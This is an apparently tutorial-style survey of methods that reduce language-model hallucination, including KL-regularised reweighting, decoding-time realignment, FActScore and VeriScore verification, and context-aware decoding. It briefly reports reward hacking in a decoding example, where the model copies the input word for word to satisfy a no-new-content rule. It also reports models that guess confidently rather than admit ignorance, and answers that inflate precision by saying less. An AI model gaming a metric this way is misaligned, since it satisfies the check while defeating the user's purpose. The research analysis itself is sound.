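# Grounded decoding and preference optimisation for factual accuracy in language models

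## Unsupported statements and the two places to penalise them

Large language models often generate statements that no evidence supports, commonly called hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" Each invented a different expansion rather than saying it did not know.

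Two families of methods try to make unsupported statements less probable. Decoding methods leave the model unchanged and alter the probabilities from which it draws each word. Training methods score answers for factual support and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make better-supported answers more likely. The engineering differs considerably, but mathematically both aim at the same target, a reweighted version of the model's existing distribution over answers.

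### How a model picks the next token

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Take a toy vocabulary of three cities and the prompt "Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace is". With logits of 2 for Paris, 1 for London and 0 for Vienna, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The system draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

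$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi(y_n \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{n-1})$$

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several ways to draw the next token. Greedy search always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Temperature sampling first divides the logits by a constant, the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of Paris rises from 0.67 to 0.87. None of these procedures uses any information about truth, so if London had the highest logit, greedy search would answer London every time.

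Under softmax, adding c to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by e^c. This property comes up throughout the subject.

### Why likelihood training leaves probability on false statements

In pretraining, developers use maximum likelihood, adjusting the model's weights to give a large body of text high probability. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect with a question about a person's birthplace. A model that almost always answered "idk, probably Paris?" would nearly always be right, but it would incur an enormous loss whenever the training text contained any other reply. A model that spreads probability over many phrasings and places, including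 Antarctica, gets a lower loss because it gives every reply in the data at least some probability. The objective therefore rewards spreading probability across answers, including wrong ones.

The data can also be wrong. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should represent the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject, which is roughly what faithful imitation of the text would produce.

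One might hope that a cleaned corpus would settle the matter. Kalai and colleagues argue that it would not, by comparing generation with a classification task. Suppose a classifier must label statements as valid or erroneous, with half the test items valid and half of them random errors. Any language model yields such a classifier: label a statement valid if the model gives it more probability than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements, they prove that

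$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{classification error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. No pattern connects a name to a date, so for a birthday absent from the corpus the classifier can do little better than a coin toss, which pushes the bound on generation errors towards one.

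In a stylised version of this setting, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss the capitals of countries, which recur constantly. In a small demonstration in an earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 was told to give the first author's birthday only if known, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. That version also stresses that the proof does not depend on predicting one word at a time, so a different architecture fitted to the same text would face the same bound.

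These bounds concern pretrained models. Later training removes many errors, but grading by accuracy favours models that guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. However, o4-mini answers almost every question and gets over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. A developer who selects models by accuracy would still choose o4-mini.

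### What retrieval adds, and what happens when the retrieved text is wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation supplies facts that the model's weights lack. A retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question x, and the system places the best few in the prompt. The model then samples its answer y from π(y | x, c), where c is the retrieved text. The prompt can therefore include a birthday that appeared only once in the training data, or never.

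This helps a great deal, but some questions have no answer in any collection, such as Kalai and colleagues' example of unlisted birthdays. The retrieved passage is also only additional context. The model's prior knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can state without any supplied text, still contributes to every logit, so the model can write something else even when the right passage is in its prompt.

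An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied text and factual if it agrees with the world. The two coincide only when the supplied text is correct, and a method can improve one while damaging the other. Suppose the retriever returns a page that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. "Sydney" is then faithful but false, "Canberra" is factual but unfaithful, and "Melbourne" is neither faithful nor factual. Context-aware decoding (CAD), which amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the supplied text, would tend to make "Sydney" more likely here.

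Much of the literature uses a related pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Kalai and colleagues (2025) define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the user's prompt, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or external reality. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead defines extrinsic hallucination as output that the training data cannot verify, which would also cover a lucky guess. In practice, nobody can check a sentence against the world directly. Chen and colleagues, who target extrinsic hallucination, reward a response when a verifier (a model that compares claims with evidence) finds no contradiction with web documents retrieved for the check. They therefore measure factuality as agreement with documents that somebody decided to trust, and if the Sydney page were among those documents,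 the reward would favour "Sydney" too.

### One target for both families

Suppose such a scorer gives each response a reward r(x, y), which is higher when the evidence supports the response better. The simplest plan is to train the model to maximise its average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this goes wrong even with a perfect reward, because the best solution puts all probability on the single highest-scoring response. If the scorer counts only errors, that response could be one short, safe sentence.

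The standard remedy charges the model for moving away from its starting point. Training changes one copy of the model, the policy π, and keeps a second copy frozen as the reference model π_ref. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues also support the penalty because the scorer is reliable only on text close to its training data.

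This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

- π*(y | x) is the probability that the ideal policy gives to response y after prompt x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the frozen reference model gives to the same response.
- r(x, y) is the reward, here a score for factual support.
- β is the weight on the KL penalty. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small β lets the reward dominate.
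- Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, calls the solution classical and states that, for every policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective. This argument holds wherever the reward comes from, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same form for human preferences and for automatic checks of correctness.

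In an example with two answers, the reference model gives the false answer probability 0.6 and the true one 0.4. The reward is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the false one, and β is 0.5. The true answer's probability is multiplied by exp(1/0.5), about 7.39, and the false answer's by exp(0), which is 1. The resulting weights are 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Dividing by their sum, Z = 3.56, raises the true answer's probability from 0.4 to about 0.83.

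The optimum puts a probability of only 0.83 on the true answer, even though the scorer is certain, because going higher would increase the divergence penalty more than the reward. The unchanged model has an expected reward of 0.4 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.40. Putting all probability on the true answer gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.46, for an objective of 0.54. The optimum gives an expected reward of 0.83 and a penalty of about 0.20, for an objective of 0.63. Lowering β to 0.25 would reduce the penalty on divergence and raise the true answer's probability to about 0.97.

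The formula multiplies the odds of the true answer by exp(gap/β), whatever the starting odds. If the reference model had given the true answer a probability of 0.001, the same reward and β would raise it only to about 0.007. An answer with zero probability stays at zero. Reweighting can strengthen what a model already partly knows, but it is a poor way to teach new facts, which is one reason to combine it with retrieval. If the false answer instead scores higher by the same margin, its probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.92.

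Korbak and colleagues connect this target to both families. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring its distribution close to π*, while decoding methods simulate π* by changing how the original model generates text. Both approaches can therefore fail in two separate ways. The target can be wrong because the reward doesn't capture what people wanted, or the approximation to the target can be poor. A better decoder or a longer training run addresses only the poor approximation.

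### At each use, or in the weights

If each answer in the two-answer case were a single token, a decoder could sample from the target distribution exactly. It would add 2 to the logit of the true answer and sample as usual, because adding r/β to a logit multiplies the odds by exp(r/β). Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so there are too many possible responses to sum over to compute Z. Decoders therefore apply a factor at every token, but the right factor depends on text they have not yet generated.

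In a simple example, a model opens a biography with either the subject's birth year or her instrument, with equal probability. It gets the year right half the time and the instrument always. With a reward of 1 for an error-free text and β at 0.5, the ideal policy opens with the year only 36% of the time. A decoder that adjusts probabilities only when it reaches the year itself still chooses that opening 50% of the time. It produces a false statement in 6.0% of texts, against 4.3% for the ideal policy and 25% for the untouched model. To do better, it needs a value for the unfinished text, which is a forecast of how the continuations will score. *Collab* (2025) notes that the exact value is unavailable in practice, so decoding methods estimate it. Under Zhang's condition for one common token-level target, the targets multiply out to the whole-response optimum only if the normalising constants,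 accumulated along a response, are the same for every response. They differ in the biography example. "The same target" is therefore exact for whole responses but only approximate for most decoders.

The approximation can still be good. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) mixed the logits of a reference model and a trained one, with weight λ on the trained model and 1 − λ on the reference. Setting λ to 2 approximates retraining with half the β. On a summarisation task, the mixtures performed much like models retrained at the corresponding strengths. *Drift* (2025) describes a related method that takes the correction from a small model. The decoder subtracts the small model's logits before training from its logits after training, divides the difference by β, and adds the result to the logits of a large model that has not been fine-tuned.

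Liu and colleagues also tested their method on hallucination, in a single qualitative example. The model had to rewrite a list of arguments about student debt as prose without adding anything. With λ near zero, the output included a claim about low-income borrowers that was not in the list. At λ = 2 the additions disappeared. At λ = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and began to lose coherence. This copying is a case of reward hacking, because it satisfies a rule against new content but defeats the purpose of the rewrite. One example proves little about how often these failures occur.

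Penalising unsupported statements during decoding adds computation every time the model is used. Mixing the logits of two models, for example, doubles decoding time and memory. If the penalty is applied in training instead, the extra computation is done beforehand. Tian and colleagues need their truthfulness scores only during training, and afterwards the model samples in the ordinary way. This favours training for a service that answers millions of questions and decoding for a trial on a few hundred.

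The available methods also depend on the user's access to the model. Adding to logits requires seeing them, so a user who receives only finished text cannot do it. That user can still filter by discarding responses that fail a check and drawing again, which takes 2.5 draws on average in the two-answer case with a perfect checker. Training requires the weights or a service that will fine-tune them.

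A decoding method is also easy to undo, because setting λ to zero restores the reference model. An operator can choose one strength for medical questions and another for fiction. A change in the weights applies to every prompt, including those unrelated to facts, and undoing it requires a saved copy of the old weights. The two kinds of method can be combined. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses the mixed distribution as a teacher and trains a model to reproduce it, so an operator can use decoding to find a good strength with little compute before training it into the weights.

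Whether a team intervenes in the decoder or in the weights, the work starts with the score, because its mistakes carry over to both the factor and the target. After the intervention, the team checks for side effects, since a model can make fewer errors simply because it says less, or can get worse at other tasks. Chen and colleagues measure hallucination on four benchmarks and general usefulness on ten, and they stop training if any usefulness score falls by more than 10%. The last step is to test on prompts of a different kind. Tian and colleagues trained on biographies of 296 people and tested on 59 others, which shows that the gain extends to new people. Only an out-of-domain test would show whether it also extends to questions about case law or chemistry.

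## Scoring a response against evidence

A long answer usually mixes supported and unsupported statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer loses most of the information. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found this mixing even within single sentences, in 40% of those in biographies written by ChatGPT. They therefore split each response into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one checkable piece of information, and measure factual precision, the share of claims that a chosen source supports.

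### A biography scored by hand

To compute FActScore automatically, a language model first rewrites the response as a list of atomic claims. For each claim, a retriever finds relevant passages in the reference source, which for biographies is Wikipedia. A verifier then receives the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?", and the claim counts as supported if "True" is the more probable answer. The score of a response y is

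$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

where A_y is the list of claims in y and C is the reference source. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers. Refusals drop out of the average.

Tian and colleagues illustrate the method with a biography of Yo-Yo Ma. It describes him as a flutist, born in Paris in 1951 and known for interpreting classical standards and collaborating across genres. It adds that he performed at the Sydney Opera House, worked closely with the violinist Lang Lang on numerous bestselling albums, and began his career at ten. The table shows this text broken into ten claims. The retriever is assumed to have found a few encyclopedia passages about the two musicians.

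| Claim | Content of the retrieved passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ma was born in 1951 | Born in 1955 | Contradicted |
| Ma was born in Paris | Born in Paris | Supported |
| Ma is a flutist | Ma is a cellist | Contradicted |
| Ma is known for interpreting classical standards | A large classical repertoire | Supported |
| Ma has collaborated across genres | Tango and bluegrass recordings | Supported |
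| Ma has performed at the Sydney Opera House | Nothing | No evidence |
| Ma worked closely with Lang Lang | Nothing | No evidence |
| Lang Lang is a violinist | Lang Lang is a pianist | Contradicted |
| Ma and Lang Lang made bestselling albums | Nothing | No evidence |
| Ma's career began at ten | Ma performed as a small child | Contradicted |

The passages support three of the ten claims, so the score is 0.30. FActScore does not distinguish the four contradicted claims from the three without evidence. It also gives every claim the same weight, so the wrong instrument lowers the score no more than a doubtful concert venue does.

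The score depends on how the extractor divides the text. If it also listed "Ma is a musician" and "Paris is in France", the same biography would score 5/12, or 0.42. SAFE, a later metric that reuses FActScore's extraction prompt, has done this in practice, splitting one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place."

Min and colleagues chose biographies because their claims are specific and Wikipedia covers them reasonably well. They paid people to check three models' biographies of 183 subjects. InstructGPT scored 42.5% and ChatGPT scored 58.3%. PerplexityAI scored 71.5%, although it had a search engine and could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% on the best-known people to 16% on the most obscure.

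### Which claims VeriScore checks

Most answers are less uniform than biographies. An explanation of a plant pigment might compare it to a superhero's cape, and FActScore would check that comparison as if it were a factual claim. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) checks only verifiable claims, each of which describes a single event or state with the details of time, place or relation needed to identify it. Its extractor skips advice, opinions and fiction. In text written by GPT-4, it found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in short stories and 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books.

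The extractor receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace pronouns with names. FActScore's extractor produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which make poor search queries because they don't name the person. In a comparison with SAFE, three annotators chose between the two methods' lists of claims from the same texts, and preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements.

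VeriScore also replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. It uses each claim as a query and gives the verifier the titles and short snippets of up to ten results. This covers far more subjects, but snippets provide little evidence. For example, GPT-4o claimed that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no snippet mentioned both the tigers and the era. Splitting a claim into parts does not always help either. Evidence that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and that he had a reputation as a great martial artist does not establish that the victory solidified his reputation.

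VeriScore is still used with newer verifiers, such as GPT-5 in *Only Say What You Know* (2026). A stronger model should misread fewer snippets, but it cannot find support for a claim when the snippets contain none.

### Support and contradiction are different tests

FActScore and VeriScore both use a support test, in which a claim counts only if the evidence backs it. Chen, Asai and colleagues use a contradiction test, as the previous section mentioned, and skip claim extraction altogether. Their verifier receives the prompt x, the whole response y and the retrieved documents C(x, y) in a single pass and returns:

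$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(x,y) \text{ contradicts nothing in } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To save time, they gather up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance. When the model produces a response, the retriever selects the eight most relevant chunks of those pages, each about 512 tokens long.

The Yo-Yo Ma biography scores zero on this test because the passages contradict four of its claims. Correcting only those four would raise the support score to 7/10 and the contradiction score to a perfect 1. Nothing in the passages bears on the claim about the Sydney Opera House, so it would still fail the support test even if it is true, and pass the contradiction test even if it is false. The claim about bestselling albums with Lang Lang would also pass the contradiction test.

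Search results often neither support nor contradict a claim. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model responses with their search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135. A test that requires support would therefore pass 55% of the claims, while a test that rejects only contradicted claims would pass 97%. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. They acknowledge that a claim in this category may be a hallucination or may just need better research.

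The contradiction test has an advantage in training when retrieval fails. If the retriever returns only irrelevant documents, every response to that prompt passes, so the model learns nothing from the failure. Under a support test, chance overlaps between a response and the documents could make one answer look better than another. The drawback of the contradiction test is that it is least likely to catch fabricated details about obscure subjects, where models also make most errors.

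Human checkers can partly avoid this problem by treating an omission as evidence. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found seven where a page should have mentioned the fact but didn't. One claim gave the actress Julia Faye a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. A verifier that receives a few chunks of text cannot check whether the rest of the page mentions the film.

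Long answers are also more likely to fail the single-pass check, because one conflict sets the whole score to zero. If each claim independently had the 2.8% chance of contradiction that Song and colleagues observed, a response with ten claims would pass 75% of the time and one with fifty claims 24% of the time.

### Confidence as a substitute for evidence

When no reliable reference text exists, or a retriever can't find one, Tian and colleagues estimate truthfulness from the model's own consistency. GPT-3.5 turns each atomic claim into a question, and the base model answers it 20 times. The system groups equivalent answers, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. The response's score is the average of its claims' scores.

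Suppose the question is "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?" and the 20 answers are 1955 eleven times, 1951 four times and five other years once each. The score is the most common answer's share, 11/20 or 0.55. The question does not contain the biography's year, so a biography with 1951 and one with 1955 would both receive 0.55. This score measures how consistently the model answers questions on a topic, so it favours responses that stay on topics where the model's answers agree. Counting only the answers that match the claim would give 0.20 to the biography with 1951 and 0.55 to the one with 1955.

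The wording of the question also affects the score. Tian and colleagues warn that a model asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half. The score would then be 0.5 because the question is ambiguous, even if the model had no doubt about the instrument. Asking "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" avoids the problem.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, ask the model to judge each claim instead of generating more answers. The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer taken from the claim, and two options, A for true and B for false. The probability the model assigns to "A" is the claim's score, and the response's score is the average over its claims. Unlike the largest-group score, this score depends on the claim itself, and it needs one prediction per claim instead of 20 sampled answers.

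The argument for self-evaluation is that recognising a right answer can be easier than producing one. With Llama-2-7B, choosing the option with the highest self-evaluated score gave 65% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 54% when the model chose an option directly. On medical exam questions, self-evaluation had no advantage, with 29.7% accuracy compared with 30.7% for choosing directly.

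Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. The rate was 80% on CommonsenseQA but close to chance on the medical questions (53%) and on TruthfulQA (51%), whose questions target popular falsehoods.

TruthfulQA shows that confidence misleads most on common misconceptions. If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, all 20 sampled answers may agree on it, and the false claim gets a perfect consistency score. An obscure fact can get a low score even though it is true, because the model may state it correctly in only three of 20 answers. Confidence separates true claims from false ones only when the model's wrong answers differ from one another.

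Models are also overconfident when they evaluate their own answers. Zhang and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by training the model to judge sampled answers to about 82,000 questions with known solutions. The rate rose to 60% on medical questions and 59% on TruthfulQA, which is still weak, and the method does require reference answers, though not for the subjects it later scores. Llama-2-7B is a small model from 2023, and Zhang and colleagues expect self-evaluation to improve with model size.

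### What checking costs, and how often it is wrong

Tian and colleagues report that professional fact-checkers in Min and colleagues' study needed about nine minutes per biography, and that checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Tian and colleagues had 3,550 biographies to score, ten for each of 355 people. At the same rates, checking them would have taken over 530 hours and cost about $14,000.

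Automated evaluation can be costly. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 to evaluate 400 GPT-4o responses with commercial models, or about $2.60 each, compared with roughly $4 for a human to check a biography. They then trained smaller open models to do the extraction and verification, which removed the fees, but the pipeline was still slow.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut VeriScore's average time per response from two minutes to under five seconds by processing sentences and claims in parallel on 32 GPUs. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their single-pass check handles two to four times as many responses as VeriScore on the same kind of task. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is another attempt to speed up VeriScore.

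An automatic verifier's error depends heavily on whether it has evidence. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge its own biographies without retrieved passages, it gave them a score of 90.1%, while human checkers gave them 58.3%. With passages, ChatGPT's score fell to 65.1%.

A smaller Llama verifier with passages gave an estimate of 75.4%. Min and colleagues added a second test, in which another model hides each word of the claim in turn and measures how predictable that word is. Counting a claim as supported only if it passed both tests lowered the estimate to 58.7%, almost exactly the human figure. But the same combination gave PerplexityAI 61.6%, ten points below its human score. The "less than 2%" error that Min and colleagues report holds only when one picks the best verifier for each model, which requires human scores.

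An average score can also be accurate when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. ChatGPT was the better judge of individual claims, but it mostly erred by marking unsupported claims as supported. The Llama combination made more mistakes, which cancelled out in the average. Errors that cancel out do little harm when ranking models over thousands of claims. Preference training needs a comparison of two answers to one prompt, so the accuracy of each verdict matters more.

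Tian and colleagues compared FActScore with human ratings before and after training a model on factuality scores. The table gives the share of correct claims.

| Test set | Rater | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Human | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 points |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 points |
| Medical questions | Human | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 points |
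| Medical questions | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 points |

On biographies, the metric scored responses about eight points too high both before and after training, so its estimate of the gain was nearly right. On medical questions, its scores were much too low before training and only slightly too low afterwards, which made the improvement look about 50% larger than human raters found. The human ratings confirm that the model improved on both tasks, but a verifier's bias can change with the text it scores.

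Human labels also contain errors. In Song and colleagues' study, three annotators agreed completely on 82% of the 50 claims that all of them checked. The best open verifier reached an F1 of 0.841 against the human labels (F1 combines the share of a verifier's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds). Some of the verifier's disagreements with the labels are probably on claims that people also disagree about.

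A team can combine several weak verifiers instead of improving one. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) scores pairs of summaries against the source document with two metrics that take little compute. One measures how similar sentences are in meaning, and the other estimates whether the document implies the summary. The metrics use different scales, so Ye and colleagues keep only which summary in each pair scores higher, and discard every pair that the metrics rank differently. They also use pairs with nearly identical wording, so that differences in style affect the scores less.

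Keeping only the pairs on which two metrics agree can make the labels more accurate. If each metric picks the better summary 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of those labels are correct. The filter discards the other 32% of pairs. If the metrics make the same mistakes, however, the filter will keep those wrong labels.

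Ye and colleagues report consistent gains across old and new models. Their task is easier than answering open questions because the source document contains all the evidence. Their scores measure faithfulness to that document rather than factuality.

### Precision rises when a model says less

Cutting the Yo-Yo Ma biography down to "Ma was born in Paris" raises its factual precision from 0.30 to 1.00 but removes two other supported facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that a model can state one correct fact far more easily than fifty without an error, and that both answers have perfect precision. Min and colleagues found that claims later in a biography are markedly less accurate, so limiting length would raise the score of every model they tested.

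The effect appears in trained models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each prompt. Average precision over six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5. But shorter answers don't necessarily lose correct content. After Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a model with their contradiction check, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Because precision rose in both cases, telling them apart requires counting the correct claims.

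VeriScore builds this count into the score. Let S be the number of supported claims in a response and |C| the number of verifiable claims. Precision is P = S/|C|. Recall is R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A response with no supported claims scores zero here. This includes refusals, which FActScore would leave out of the average.

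When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(|C| + K). Song and colleagues used a K of 26 for biographies. With that value, the original Yo-Yo Ma biography scores 6/36, or 0.17, the one-claim version scores 2/27, or 0.07, and the version with four corrections scores 14/36, or 0.39. The ranking is now sensible, but the formula favours longer responses. While S is below K, an extra claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported exceeds half the current score. At a score of 0.5, for example, adding a claim with only a 30% chance of being supported raises the expected score. Under plain precision, the same claim would help only if the response's precision were below 30%.

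Song and colleagues observed the bias toward longer responses when scoring two versions of GPT-3.5. One wrote about 16 sentences per response and scored 56.0, while the other wrote about 9 and scored 43.5, largely because its recall was lower. The researchers doubt that longer answers are always better, especially when the question needs only a short one.

The choice of K is also somewhat arbitrary. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from all tested models' responses in a domain, so adding a model that makes many claims can lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims instead, which gives a smaller K, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of Song and colleagues. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues drop K and report precision and the number of supported claims side by side. Min and colleagues similarly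 recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside FActScore.

Even together, precision and the number of supported claims do not measure relevance. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked their model "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, gave no details of his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on both measures. To catch such padding, Tian and colleagues use GPT-3.5 to judge whether each claim in a medical answer is relevant to the question, and they count only claims that are both correct and relevant.

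## Decoding that contrasts answers with and without the retrieved text

The scores in the previous section need a finished claim, but a decoder has to choose each token before the claim is complete. Context-aware decoding (CAD) uses a simpler signal from the model itself, which requires no verifier or training. It runs the model twice at every step, once with the retrieved text in the prompt and once without, and favours the tokens that the text makes more probable.

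### How the contrast works

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced CAD for models that overlook the passage in their prompt. They treat the model's prediction without the passage as a measure of its prior knowledge. For each candidate token, CAD divides the probability with the passage c by the probability without it, raises this ratio to a power α, and multiplies the result by the probability with the passage:

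$$\tilde p(y_t) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \left( \frac{p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A logit differs from a log probability only by a constant shared by all tokens, and softmax removes that constant. With z_c for the logits with the passage and z_0 for the logits without it, the rule becomes

$$\tilde p = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z_c - \alpha\,z_0\big]$$

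Setting α to zero gives ordinary decoding. The formula has the same form as the target distribution in the first section, applied to one token at a time, with the model that sees the passage as the reference model, the logarithm of the ratio as the reward, and α as 1/β. However, this reward measures only how much the passage changed the token's probability, not whether the passage is true or whether the token follows from it.

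Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA, a model from early 2023, the passage "Argentina won the FIFA World Cups in 1978, 1986 and 2022" and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. It still answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date. The table shows this example with illustrative logits and only two candidate tokens.

| Decoding | Logit of "Three" | Logit of "Two" | Probability of "Three" |
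|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| With the passage | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| CAD, α = 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 |

Without the passage, the logit for "Two" is 3 higher than the logit for "Three". Adding the passage reduces this gap by 2.5, so "Two" is still ahead by 0.5. CAD with an α of 1 applies the 2.5 shift a second time. In this example, any α above 0.2 makes "Three" the more probable answer.

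### Early results on altered passages

The standard test of this behaviour is NQ-Swap, which Longpre and colleagues built in 2021 from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries with supporting Wikipedia text. They took questions whose answer is a named entity and replaced that entity in the text with another. One altered passage dates Ireland's secession from the United Kingdom to 1971, so the test counts "1971" as correct and "1922" as wrong. NQ-Swap therefore measures faithfulness to the supplied text, so a model with a perfect score would repeat the false statement every time.

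With α set to 1, Shi and colleagues raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the original NQ passages. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, they used an α of 0.5, and the model's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, rose from 76.8 to 87.8. They also tested seven sizes of OPT model and found that the gain on NQ-Swap increased with size, which suggests that larger models of that generation relied more on their prior knowledge.

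FLAN-T5 was the exception. On the original NQ passages, CAD lowered the accuracy of the 11B version from 85.5% to 82.5% and the 3B version from 81.8% to 80.3%. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to FLAN-T5's instruction training, which included NQ. FLAN-T5 already answered most questions correctly from these passages, so CAD had far more right answers to disrupt than errors to fix. Later models also follow their passages more often than LLaMA did, so these losses matter more than they seemed to in 2023.

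### When the passage and the model already agree

Suppose the right answer, A, has a logit of 4.0 with the passage and 4.5 without it, while a wrong answer, B, has 2.0 with the passage and 0.5 without it. A is much more probable than B in both cases, with a probability of 0.88 with the passage and 0.98 without it. But at an α of 1, the adjusted logit of A is 8.0 − 4.5 = 3.5 and that of B is 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the probability of A falls from 0.88 to 0.50. This happens because the passage made B somewhat more probable, perhaps by mentioning it in passing, and CAD extrapolates from that change.

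*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives a real example of CAD introducing an error. The question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage named Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly both with and without the passage, but CAD answered Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

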